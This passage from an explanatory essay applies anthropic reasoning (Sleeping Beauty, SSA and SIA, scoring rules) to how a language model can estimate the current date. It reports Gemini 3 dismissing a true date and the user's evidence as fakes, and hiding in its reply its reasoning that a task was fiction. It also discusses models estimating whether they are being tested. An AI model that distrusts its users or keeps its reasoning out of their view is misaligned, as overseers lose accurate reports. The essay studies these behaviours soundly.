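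In some cases the two rules agree, and an agent without a clock can still learn a good deal. Halpern discusses a puzzle by John Collins about a prisoner with two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other. The prisoner knows that one clock is right but has no idea which. He also knows that a fair coin toss has determined whether his light will go out at midnight (heads) or stay on (tails). When the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is still on, he can rule out the case in which the fast clock is right and the coin landed heads. Three equally likely cases remain, so his credence in heads falls to one third, as does his credence that the fast clock is right. Seeing the light on changes his beliefs about both the world and the time, and a clue in a conversation can do the same for a run of a language model.

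### What corresponds to Sunday

On Sunday, Beauty knows the day, hears the plan and has settled credences. A model has no such moment in training, which adjusts its weights on batch after batch of text from many different years and never requires it to consider its own future. The nearest equivalent is when the developer freezes the weights, but any credence about the present that the model has learned by then is about when people wrote the text.

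Neal doubts that the puzzle is about updating, since all Beauty retains from Sunday is common knowledge about the set-up. He offers a version in which nobody forgets anything. A sailor visits two ports, and in each there is a woman who wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin and will have a child with one of them if it lands heads, and with both if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he will choose the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not yet read. Suppose you are his child and know all this, but don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your birth was certain after tails and had an even chance after heads, so your credence in heads should be one third. If you then look in the guide and find that your city comes first, your birth was certain either way, and your credence should rise to one half.

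Much like the child, a run never had an earlier credence to revise and doesn't need one. All it needs from training is claims that do not depend on the time, such as when its data ends, how soon after that companies release models, how long people go on using them, and how traffic usually grows and shrinks. From these it can work out a credence $P(w)$ in each history $w$ before it considers its context. Developers could prepare a model better by training it on an account of how people used its predecessors, much as the researchers explain the experiment to Beauty on Sunday.

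### Evidence in the context

Let $M_d(w)$ be the number of runs of every kind on date $d$ in history $w$, and let $P(e\mid d,w)$ be the chance that a run on that date has the context $e$. Then

$$C(\text{now is }d\mid e)\;\propto\;\sum_w P(w)\,M_d(w)\,P(e\mid d,w).$$

The product of the last two factors is the expected number of runs on that date with this text, so this is the counting rule from Halpern's paper applied to dates. SSA would also divide each history's terms by the size of its reference class, which matters only if more than one history is possible.

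Suppose we know that 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent of a model's runs fall in the four successive quarters of a year. The context mentions a software version that the model does not recognise. Such a version appears in 1 per cent of first-quarter runs, and the share doubles every quarter as more people install it.

| All numbers invented | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
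| Share of the year's runs | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of an unfamiliar version | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| The two multiplied | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Credence after reading it | 3% | 15% | 41% | 41% |

The fourth quarter has half as many runs as the third, but an unfamiliar version is twice as common among them, so the two quarters are equally likely. Based on the software alone, the fourth quarter would have seemed most likely, and based on the traffic alone, the third would have.

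The chance that the context contains no unfamiliar version is 99, 98, 96 and 92 per cent in the four quarters, so finding none barely changes the credences. The credence in the fourth quarter falls from 20 to 19 per cent. Most conversations contain nothing newer than the cutoff, whenever they take place, so finding nothing new is very weak evidence that the date is early, though finding something new can be strong evidence that it is late. If the context contained an unfamiliar version and also showed that it came out at the start of the third quarter, the credences in the first two quarters would drop to zero and the other two would be 50 per cent each.

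The chances are hard to estimate. The model has no data from after its cutoff, so it has to extrapolate from how often new versions came out before then. The chance for the first quarter is not zero, because training data often contains less about the period just before the cutoff and an unfamiliar version may therefore be an old one. Clues can also share a cause. Someone who updates all their software at once may mention two unfamiliar versions, and the second then adds almost no evidence about the date. If the model treated the two as independent, it would wrongly raise the probability of the fourth quarter from 41 to 62 per cent.

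A missing date is a clue of the same kind, since it makes a run more likely to come from a programmer's own software. How it bears on the present date depends on how the mix of users changes. Suppose a company moves its app to each new model as it comes out, while programmers leave older software running on the old one. Undated runs might then make up 40 per cent of runs in each of the first two quarters, 50 per cent in the third and 80 per cent in the fourth (invented figures again). Reading a context without a date would shift the credences from 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent to about 8, 23, 38 and 31. If programmers instead learned over time to add the date, a missing date would make the early quarters more likely.

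It is easy to count a missing date as evidence twice, because traffic figures that cover only undated runs already include its effect. The missing date also changes how the model should interpret other clues in the conversation, since programmers mention software versions more often than people who chat in an app.

### The same question, sent many times

Thousands of users may send a model only the question "What year is it?", and all of those runs then have exactly the same context. A long conversation about one family's broken boiler almost certainly happens only once. If the mix of conversations stays the same from month to month, the counting rule gives the short and long histories odds of 20:80 in both cases. Neal's method, full non-indexical conditioning, treats the two cases differently.

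Neal tells people to condition on everything they remember, however irrelevant it seems, but only on the fact that somebody with those memories exists, not on the "indexical" fact that they are that person. His experiment with an unknown number of subjects, from 1 to 20, shows why the irrelevant details matter. Suppose each subject tosses a coin three times and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject having recorded that sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9 per cent. But you also know your age, your hair colour, your school and whether you like rice pudding. Hardly anyone fits the full description, so the chance that some subject does is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability of 20 is then 9.5 per cent, the same as when you used the fact that the researchers recruited you.

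For a model, let $p$ be the chance that any single run has exactly this context, and $n$ the number of runs in a history. The chance that at least one run has it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is so small that $np$ is also small, this probability is very close to $np$, so four times as many runs make the context about four times as likely to occur. When $np$ is large, the probability is close to 1 in every history, so the existence of such a run is no evidence about which history is real. Suppose the invented model handles a million conversations a month, so the short history contains 12 million runs and the long one 48 million.

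| Context (all numbers invented) | Chance per run | Occurs at least once, short history | Occurs at least once, long history | Short : long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What year is it?" and nothing else | 1 in 1,000 | practically certain | practically certain | 50:50 |
| A fairly unusual opening | 1 in 12 million | 63% | 98% | 39:61 |
| A long, detailed conversation | 1 in a trillion | 0.0012% | 0.0048% | 20:80 |

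The estimated date changes with the odds. For the long conversation, the median is 18 months after release. For the bare question, Neal's method gives only the odds between histories, so to get a date the run must also divide its credence equally among its duplicates. The median is then 9.6 months. A user who adds a few paragraphs about a boiler would move the run's estimate by more than eight months, even though boilers have nothing to do with when developers retire models.

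As far as histories are concerned, Neal's method and Halpern's dividing rule come to the same thing. Both keep each history's original probability and discard the histories in which nobody is in the agent's state. Neal reaches one third for Beauty, where the dividing rule gives one half, because he describes her state more fully. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and her heart rate will not be identical on the two days. Suppose she notices a detail that had a chance $q$ of occurring at each waking, independently. Her credence in Heads becomes

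$$\frac{q}{q+1-(1-q)^2}=\frac{1}{3-q}.$$

With no distinguishing detail ($q=1$), this is one half. It falls to 40 per cent if the detail has an even chance of occurring ($q=1/2$), and to almost exactly one third if the detail is very rare.

Titelbaum considers this sensitivity a serious fault in the dividing rule, since a cough in the middle of a researcher's question would be enough to lower Beauty's credence. His own argument uses a deliberate detail. In Technicolor Beauty, a friend on the research team rolls a fair die. If the result is odd, he leaves a red sheet of paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and a blue one for Tuesday. If it is even, he swaps the colours. The die has nothing to do with the coin. Beauty wakes and sees red. She now has a name for today, "the red day", and has learned that she is awake on it. That was certain after tails, when she wakes on both days, and had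 an even chance after heads:

$$P(\text{Heads}\mid\text{awake on the red day})=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1}=\frac13.$$

Titelbaum argues that this result also applies to the original problem, though one could object that the colored paper makes this a different problem. After Beauty wakes and before she notices the paper, she is in the same position as the original Beauty. She is certain to see either red or blue, and either will leave her credence at one third, so it should be one third already.

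Suppose an operator's software adds a long random serial number to every context. The number carries no information about the date or the retirement decision. Yet under Neal's method, a run whose context otherwise contained only "What year is it?" would move from 50:50 to 20:80, favoring a long service life, on reading the number, whatever it was. The same shift can happen without a serial number, because software usually picks each word of a model's reply at random from the probabilities the model computes, and the reply becomes part of the context. If each of 20 words in a reply could equally well have been one of two alternatives, reading those random choices would be enough to bring the run's odds to about 20:80.

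Such a trivial difference should not matter. Neal avoids the problem by applying his method only to universes too small to contain two observers with exactly the same memories. He regards two perfectly identical wakings as arguably impossible, and he warns that thought experiments with fantastic assumptions can mislead. The restriction is reasonable for people, but exact duplicates are routine for language models. The simplest fix is to treat a bare question as if it were about to receive a serial number, which gives 20:80 in every case and agrees with the counting rule.

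Someone who follows SSA can resist that last step. If Beauty treats today as a random draw from her wakings, the chance of seeing red is one half whether the coin lands heads or tails, so seeing red gives her no evidence about the coin and she stays at one half. Likewise, if the reference class is all of the model's runs, SSA gives 50:50 with or without a serial number. Technicolor Beauty therefore counts against any method whose answer depends on whether duplicates exist, but it counts against SSA only for those who accept Titelbaum's view that Beauty, on seeing the paper, learns that she is awake on the red day.

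### Models reasoning from a single conversation

*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, a blog post by sphelps, illustrates what models can infer from their contexts. On 9 May 2026, sphelps gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and also to Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and published one reply from each of the four. The prompt told the model to treat the conversation as its only sample of the world since its cutoff, and to state each inference with its evidence and a level of confidence. All four contexts already gave the date, so the replies don't show how well a model would estimate it unaided, and four replies would be too few to measure that anyway.

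The closest match to the invented software example came from Claude Code, where the model's context described the user's computer and included the string "7.0.0-15-generic". Opus 4.7 inferred with medium confidence that the Linux operating system had reached version 7, because it remembered a version around 6.13 from before its cutoff. It added that the string might come from a relabelled system, and chose this as the claim it would most like to check. In the same reply, it listed its own existence as its most certain inference, because its training data could not have contained the name of its own release. This is a sensible way to set an earliest date, though a developer can put a model's name into its fine-tuning data.

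In the web app, Opus 4.7 inferred too much from missing evidence. It was highly confident that the economy was running normally, partly because nothing in its system prompt hinted at disruption, but a company would probably write much the same prompt in a recession. GPT-5.5 declined to draw any conclusion about wars or the economy. Even facts stated in the context could be unreliable. The contexts of GPT-5.5 and of Opus 4.7 on the web gave the user's location as London, while Gemini's gave it as Loughborough. sphelps points out that the two Opus 4.7 replies had almost no inferences in common, although the weights were the same.

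A companion post, sphelps's *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, contains something close to the counting rule. In it, sphelps asked Opus 4.7 how likely it was that their conversation was a test, and the model first answered 30 to 40 per cent. When pressed to count runs, it guessed that developers send such questions in tests 1,000 to 100,000 times a year, while ordinary users ask them 10 to 100 times. From this it derived odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a test, or a credence of 99.9 per cent. It then took into account the rest of its context, including memory files about the user's past work, and settled on 45 per cent because few testers would bother to invent such files.

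The model's reply labelled this a correction to the reference class, but under SIA the choice of reference class makes no difference. The model had multiplied the number of runs by the chance of its exact context, which is the right method, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Earlier in the reply, it had estimated that faking such files would cost more than about 95 per cent of comparable tests spend on a prompt. Even if the remaining 5 per cent of tests and every ordinary conversation all included such files, the odds would still be 50 to 1 in favour of a test, or 98 per cent. For the odds to be even, only one test in a thousand could contain them, and nothing in the reply supports a figure that low.

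## Test runs, and dates the model suspects are invented

The probability that a conversation is a test also affects the model's estimate of the date. Developers run a model many times before they release it, and testers can write any date into its context. The model therefore has to assign some probability to dates before its release, and some to the possibility that a date in its context is invented.

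### Runs before release

Language models are released months after their training data is frozen. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* summarises a talk by an engineer who has worked on software tools for Google's Gemini models. He puts the gap at six to twelve months, which covers preparing the data, training and evaluation. This is one engineer's rough figure, and some gaps are shorter, such as about two months for Claude Fable 5.1.

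The model already runs during this period. In reinforcement learning, which often follows supervised fine-tuning, the model writes replies, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Employees and outside testers then question the finished model. The replies in training come from earlier versions of the weights, but the model can't determine during a run whether its weights are final.

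The invented model has 1,000 public runs that begin with only "Hello", of which 100, 300, 400 and 200 fall in the four quarters of its service. If the developer also sends "Hello" 250 times in the quarter before release, a model given only this word should assign that quarter a probability of 20 per cent. The probabilities of the four public quarters then fall to 8, 24, 32 and 16 per cent. Pre-release runs also affect the estimate when the length of service is unknown. For the model with 12 or 48 months of service, adding three months' worth of traffic before release moves the median date from 18 to 15 months after release under SIA, and from 9.6 to 8.6 months under SSA.

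Only tests with the same context as the present run belong in this count. Testers have little reason to send a bare "Hello", but they often send exam questions and contrived moral dilemmas. For such contexts, a large share of the matching runs could occur in the months before release. But testing continues after release. Outside researchers mostly experiment on models that are already public, so even certainty that a run is a test would not establish that the date is early.

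Even the earliest test of a finished model usually takes place some months after its training data ends, so the cutoff year isn't a good guess even if the model suspects it is being tested. A model with that suspicion should move its estimate to only slightly before the release date.

### The odds that a stated date is true

Let $t$ be the probability that the run is a test, given everything in the context except the date. Let $f$ be the share of tests that carry an invented date later than the real one, and $r$ the share of real runs, meaning runs for ordinary users, that carry the true date. When a run reads a date later than its cutoff, the odds are

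$$\text{true}:\text{invented}=(1-t)\,r\;:\;t\,f.$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of runs are tests, 20 per cent of tests carry an invented later date, and 90 per cent of real runs carry a true one. The odds are then $0.99\times0.9$ to $0.01\times0.2$, or about 445 to 1, in favour of the stated date. If half of all runs are tests, the odds are still 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent.

| Probability that the run is a test (all numbers invented) | True : invented, if 20% of tests carry an invented date | True : invented, if every test does |
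|---|---|---|
| 1% | 445 : 1 | 89 : 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 : 1 | 1 : 1.1 |
| 82% | 1 : 1 | 1 : 5 |
| 99.9% | 1 : 222 | 1 : 1,110 |

So to conclude that the date is probably false, a model must think either that more than 82 per cent of runs like this one are tests or that far more than one in five tests carry an invented date. The middle column also understates the odds that the date is true, because it leaves out tests that carry the true date. If 60 per cent of tests carried it and half of all runs were tests, the odds would be 7.5 to 1 rather than 4.5 to 1.

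A date within a few years after the model's training cutoff deserves more trust than other dates, because real runs take place in that period, while testers can choose any year. The Stanford study of verb tense used system prompts giving each year from 1900 to 2250, and only 3 of those 351 years fall in the three years after any given cutoff. Suppose that half of all runs are tests and that one in five invented dates falls within the model's period of service. For a date in that period, the odds that it is real rise from 4.5 to 1 to 22.5 to 1. A date of 2075 is probably invented, since hardly any real runs will take place then. If a model's training data runs to 2024, a context that gives the date as 2019 must be wrong.

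Suspicion is also reasonable when the context contradicts itself, for example if the system prompt gives a date in March but an attached log has entries from June. Such a run may still not be a test, because a programmer may have typed the date into the system prompt and never updated it. If 2 per cent of real runs carry a stale date of this kind, and 1 per cent of runs are tests, stale dates are about ten times as common as invented ones. A stale date is too early, so a model that doubts the date it has read will usually do better to guess a later one.

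### Gemini 3 in November 2025

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts Andrej Karpathy's report of an argument with Gemini 3, which took the year to be earlier than 2025. Karpathy had access to the model one day before its public release on 18 November 2025. When he told it the date, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It replied that they were AI-generated fakes and described the details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once it could search, it confirmed the headlines he had shown it, wrote "My internal clock was wrong", and apologised.

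Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had evidence against what he was telling it, and some resistance was reasonable. But other users saw similar behaviour in the released model. They could read summaries of its chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a request before it answers.

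One user asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter he or she writes about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction, partly because it could not verify that GPT-5 existed. Its reply gave the requested edits with no hint of this reasoning. Another user reported that the model doubted the date in a substantial fraction of programming sessions and sometimes doubted its own web searches.

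In February 2026, a third user asked who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had called news reports from 2026 a sign of satire or an alternate reality. In its reasoning about a different question, it concluded that the search results were probably simulated and that it was being tested, and it cited the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence. A stated date is evidence of a test only if such dates appear more often in tests than in ordinary conversations, and these users' ordinary conversations included them.

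These users saw only text, so the claim that the model believed the year was 2024 is an inference, and not all of their reports support it. The third user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it first spent a lot of time and text on the supposed hypothetical. If a credence is what a run would state or act on after reasoning, most of those runs gave the true date enough credence to answer by it, but Karpathy's run did not. The conversations weren't chosen at random, so we can't tell from them how often the behaviour occurs.

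The explanations for it are even more speculative. BusinessGhana reports that the training data "apparently" ended in 2024, which would explain why 2025 was unfamiliar but not why the model resisted correction. The newsletter writer suspected that Google had used too many tests in reinforcement learning, which left the model too ready to treat any task as a test. This makes some sense, because every run during training really is a training exercise, so assuming so would never produce an error there, just as treating the cutoff as the present never does. Another user wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read. If that training taught the model to distrust strange text, it might also have made the model distrust unexpected news.

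Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a more general tendency. If developers supply a hypothetical scenario that contradicts real-world facts, such as one in which crabs never existed, the model may fall back on its training data. News from after the cutoff can look much like such a scenario. Google recommends explicitly telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session. That should help the model accept a true date, but it would make the model accept an invented one just as readily.

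### What the model would have to assume

A model can conclude that a stated date is invented even if it estimates that tests are rare. Suppose it puts the share of tests at 1 per cent but also estimates that only one real run in a thousand takes place as late as the stated date. The weight on a true date falls from 0.891 to 0.000891, while the weight on an invented one stays at 0.002. The odds are now about 2.2 to 1 that the date is invented. The mistake is in the assumption about when real runs happen, and a model would make it if it had learned to treat its cutoff as the present.

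Even then, Karpathy's articles and images should have changed the result. If someone who invents a date supplies convincing, matching news stories only 5 per cent of the time, while someone who gives the true date can always supply them, the stories multiply the odds in favour of the stated date by 20, to about 9 to 1. To remain unconvinced, a model must assume that forgeries are far more common than this. If it assumes that an invented date always comes with perfect forgeries, no document that a user shows it can count as evidence of the date.

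Karpathy's run changed its answer when its own search tool returned the same headlines. This makes sense if a user can fake a screenshot more easily than a search result. But a tester can also simulate the search tool, and the model's reasoning raised that possibility in other users' sessions. No single piece of text proves that a date is real, so the run has to estimate how often someone would bother to fake all of it. Almost nobody would do that for a routine question about who runs a government department.

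Complete disbelief in the stated date would not have justified answering 2024 either. If the training data ended in 2024, a test before release would most likely have taken place in 2025.

### Where the disbelief comes from

In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update of 14 June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured this behaviour and traced much of it to one phase of training. The team wanted to know why deleting bad examples from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often fails to remove a bad habit, and "date confusion" was one of three habits it examined.

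Its test consists of 800 prompts that ask the model to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model reads each response, including the reasoning, and judges whether it expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that do. All 800 prompts were tests, but the team did this work in 2026, so the doubt was mistaken. The score doesn't measure how strong the doubt was or whether it made the summary worse.

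To find the source of the date confusion, the researchers compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of Olmo 3, a later member of the family that van Adrichem and colleagues studied. The finished Gemini 3 Flash showed the confusion, but the finished Olmo did not. The cause could be the base model, the fine-tuning prompts or the replies to those prompts, since the two models differ in all three. So the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and prepared several sets of replies to them. One set was the original Olmo replies, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one each. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set.

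Date confusion persisted when the model was fine-tuned on Gemini's replies but not when it was fine-tuned on the original Olmo replies, although the base model and the prompts were the same. When Kimi and GLM were the teachers, each student's score also roughly followed its teacher's. Google DeepMind concludes that the confusion comes largely from the fine-tuning replies.

This limits how much the training cutoff can explain. Every version of Gemini 3 Flash in the comparison had the same pre-training data and the same cutoff. A model whose pre-training stops before 2026 can evidently learn to summarise a document from 2026 without objecting to it. Treating the cutoff as the present may make doubt possible, but the example replies largely determine whether the model expresses that doubt.

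The team next looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, the Gemini reply or the Olmo reply mentioned a date. The team changed only these and got the following results for the fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash.

| The 734 prompts with date mentions | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini replies | Olmo replies | occurs |
| Olmo replies | Gemini replies | does not occur |
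| deleted | Gemini replies | hardly changes, so it still occurs |
| deleted | Olmo replies | hardly changes, so it still does not occur |

About 7 per cent of the examples were enough to produce the habit. Replacing the replies in those examples prevented it, but deleting the examples barely helped. The replacement replies show the model how to treat a date in an ordinary way. When the examples are deleted instead, the model isn't shown how to treat dates, and it behaves in a way that fits the rest of Gemini's replies.

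Google DeepMind offers two possible explanations for this and does not choose between them. The remaining replies may contain mild versions of the habit that the filter missed. Or the model may learn from thousands of examples what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and then behave as that assistant would, even in situations the examples don't cover. The team also considered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits from unrelated data. Researchers have found this when the two models start from the same initial weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights, so the team counts its results as evidence against this explanation.

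The newsletter writer guessed that the doubts about dates come from a general suspicion of tests. In experiments relevant to this guess, the team also swapped or deleted the 2,327 prompts for which either model's reply mentioned that it might be in a simulation. Date confusion changed no more than expected from the amount of Gemini data in the mixture. This is evidence against the idea that the model doubts the date because it suspects a simulation, but the filter selected nearly a quarter of ordinary prompts and may be too broad to isolate that suspicion.

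The guess about reinforcement learning holds up slightly better. Google DeepMind's preceding update, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, reports that Gemini models with only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the production models on a range of safety tests. Date confusion also appears in Gemini without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't require that phase. But if an earlier Gemini model acquired the habit through reinforcement learning and then wrote replies for its successor's fine-tuning data, the successor would learn it from that data. The study doesn't establish how the first model to pass on the habit acquired it.

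It is also unclear how specific the habit is to Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's openly available Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about dates, but not much more often than Qwen.

For a developer who wants to remove the habit, the study favours adding good examples over deleting bad ones. The good examples could show the model treating a date months or years after the cutoff as normal, and responding to surprising news like someone back from a long expedition without a telephone. The developer would still need some examples with impossible or contradictory dates, or the model might learn to accept any date it reads.

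### Putting a number on being tested

The odds for a stated date depend on $t$, the probability that the run is a test, which the model has to estimate. In the conversation sphelps published, Claude Opus 4.7 changed its estimate from about 35 per cent to 99.9 per cent and then to 45 per cent as it changed which runs it compared itself with.

The model began with all Claude Code sessions and guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of them were tests. It raised this estimate because ordinary users rarely ask a model how likely it is to be in a test, and because no programming task came before the question. It then lowered the estimate to 35 per cent because the context looked lived-in, with a real email address and memory files about the user's laptop problems and choice of software tools. The SIA-style count that gave 99.9 per cent, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, covered only runs with this sort of question,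 and the 35 per cent figure covered only those that also had a lived-in context.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many groups, each with a different frequency. The problem is separate from the dispute over which observers SSA should count. In principle, the simple answer is to use everything in the context, since the narrower groups are just the broader ones with more evidence added. In practice, nobody has statistics for the narrowest group, which may contain only one run. The model had to guess how strong each piece of evidence was, and its guesses were inconsistent.

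Some variations that the user asked about show this. The model's stated credence in a test was 35 per cent with the memory files and 55 per cent without them. By Bayes' theorem, the files are then about 2.3 times as common in ordinary conversations as in tests. But in the later count, adding the lived-in context lowered the odds in favour of a test from 1,000 to 1 to slightly less than even, so much the same evidence counted for a factor of about 1,200. By that count, the credence in a test should have been close to 99.9 per cent for a session with no memory files.

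The weight given to the question shifted just as much. Rising from a starting figure of 5 to 10 per cent to 55 per cent without the memory files requires the question to be roughly 11 to 23 times as common in tests as in ordinary use. Reaching 1,000 to 1 from the same start requires it to be 9,000 to 19,000 times as common. Counting runs and weighing evidence are the same calculation done in a different order, so the two answers should have matched.

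The model checked its numbers against each other, but part of the check was circular. It subtracted the 20 points it had assigned to the memory files from 55 per cent, got 35, and called this consistent, even though the 20 points were just the difference between 55 and 35. It also found that 35 per cent conflicted with its count, and explained that it had paid too much attention to vivid details of the context and too little to how often testers ask such questions. That is a common human error and may be a fair diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the new number is any better.

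These figures may not express stable credences. The user had already argued that tests should dominate by orders of magnitude, told the model not to hedge, and invited it to admit that it had been overconfident or underconfident. A model that tends to agree with its user would have raised its estimate whatever it had thought before. But a person might also move from 35 to 45 per cent after hearing a new argument, and that would not show that she had no opinion.

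Distinguishing these possibilities would take more than one conversation. Researchers could ask the same question a hundred times in otherwise the same context. They could put the counting argument before the first estimate in half of the runs, and in others replace it with an equally confident argument that tests are rare. If the final answers clustered around one value, the model would have something like a credence, but if they followed whichever argument came last, they would mostly reflect the prompt.

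The difference between 35 and 45 per cent hardly matters for the date. With the earlier invented figures for how often tests and real runs carry dates, these credences give odds of about 8 to 1 and 5.5 to 1 that a stated date is true. At 99.9 per cent, the odds are 222 to 1 that it is invented. A run that stopped at the first count would therefore reject a date that it would accept if it continued for a few more paragraphs. A developer could narrow the range considerably by counting in its logs how many tests and how many ordinary conversations contain such a question.

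## What a calibrated belief about the date would look like

Suppose the invented model will be in service for either 12 or 48 months. In a run with no date given, the probability that it is in its first year of service is either 40 or 62.5 per cent, depending on the principle used. A single conversation cannot show which figure is better, because it takes place on one date and both figures allow for that date. Checking a probability takes many runs, and for dates the result depends on how the runs are counted.

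### Scoring a probability

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 80 per cent of the days for which she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a common measure of how far a model falls short of this on multiple-choice exams. The measure sorts the model's answers into ten bands by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. When asked the year, the smaller OLMo2 model gives 2023 an average probability of about 60 per cent. That answer is always wrong in public use, so the gap is about 60 percentage points.

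Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but tells people nothing about the day ahead. A scoring rule also rewards forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones, by attaching a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports exactly what she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and consider what she expects to lose by reporting 80 or 100 per cent:

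$$\text{squared error:}\quad 0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16\ \text{ for 80\%},\qquad 0.2\times1^2=0.20\ \text{ for 100\%}$$

$$\text{absolute error:}\quad 0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32\ \text{ for 80\%},\qquad 0.2\times1=0.20\ \text{ for 100\%}$$

Squared error, known as the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, but absolute error is not, because a forecaster can lower her expected penalty by exaggerating her confidence. The log score, which is also proper, sets the penalty at $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability she gave to what happened. It suits dates well because the penalty doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining probability among the wrong dates. The penalty is infinite if she gave the true date zero probability.

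A fair test of calibration has to include runs from the model's whole period of use. Suppose a model that sees only "Hello" gives the four quarters of the year probabilities of 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent, in line with its traffic. If a researcher sends "Hello" a thousand times on one afternoon in February, the model gives the correct quarter only 10 per cent each time. The forecast looks poor, but over the whole year it is perfectly calibrated. A model that always names that afternoon's date would score better on the researcher's test.

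### Adding up penalties or averaging them

When the length of that period is uncertain, there are two natural ways to combine the penalties. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, worked them out for Sleeping Beauty, using the Brier score. Let $p$ be the credence in Heads that she has at every waking. After Heads she incurs a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ once. After Tails she incurs $p^2$ twice, and one can either add these two penalties or average them:

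$$\text{total: }\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12\cdot2p^2,\qquad \text{average: }\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12\,p^2.$$

Expected total inaccuracy is smallest at the thirder's credence, $p=1/3$, where it is $1/3$, compared with $3/8$ at $p=1/2$. Expected average inaccuracy is smallest at the halfer's credence, $p=1/2$, where it is $1/4$, compared with $5/18$ at $p=1/3$. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, extends this result from the Brier score to every strictly proper scoring rule, including the log score.

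The same method works for dates. All runs with the same context make the same forecast, because the model does the same calculation each time. Let $q(t)$ be the probability this forecast gives to month $t$, so that a run in month $t$ incurs a log penalty of $-\ln q(t)$. A history $w$ has prior probability $P(w)$ and contains $n_t(w)$ runs with this context in month $t$, and $N(w)$ in all. The expected total penalty is

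$$\sum_w P(w)\sum_t n_t(w)\,[-\ln q(t)]=-\sum_t A_t\ln q(t),\qquad A_t=\sum_w P(w)\,n_t(w).$$

Here $A_t$ is the expected number of runs in month $t$. To find the best forecast, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from month $s$ to month $t$. For each unit moved, the penalty falls by $A_t/q(t)$ and rises by $A_s/q(s)$. At the best forecast no such move helps, so $A_t/q(t)$ must be the same for every month. This gives

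$$q(t)=\frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s},$$

which is SIA's answer. If one averages the penalties within each history before combining the histories, each $n_t(w)$ becomes a share:

$$B_t=\sum_w P(w)\,\frac{n_t(w)}{N(w)}.$$

These shares already add up to 1, so the best forecast is $q(t)=B_t$. SSA gives the same forecast when the reference class contains only the runs with this context.

For the model with 12 or 48 months of service and 1,000 "Hello" runs a month, the first formula gives a 40 per cent probability that a run falls in the first year (12,000 of the 30,000 expected runs), and the second gives 62.5 per cent. When the question is only whether the run falls in the first year or later, each forecast has the lower expected log penalty under its own way of counting.

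| Forecast for the first year (invented model) | Expected penalty per run, adding up all runs | Expected penalty, averaging within each history |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 62.5% | 0.78 | 0.66 |

### What the records can show

Usage records from one model can't show which principle to use. If the developer retires the model after 12 months, all its runs were in the first year, and the average penalty per run is 0.47 for the 62.5 per cent forecast and 0.92 for the 40 per cent forecast. If the model stays in service for 48 months, only a quarter of its runs were in the first year, and the 40 per cent forecast does better, with 0.61 against 0.85. Within a single history, the total penalty is the average multiplied by the number of runs, so the same forecast does better by either measure. Which forecast that is depends on how long the model lasted. In hindsight, the best forecast would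 have been 100 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second, but neither principle gives those figures in advance.

Now suppose there are 100 such models, half of which last 12 months and half 48. If a researcher pools all their "Hello" runs, 40 per cent fall in the first year after their model's release. If she instead calculates the first-year share for each model and averages the results, she gets 62.5 per cent. Both figures correctly describe the same records. More data will make each figure more precise, but the two will still differ.

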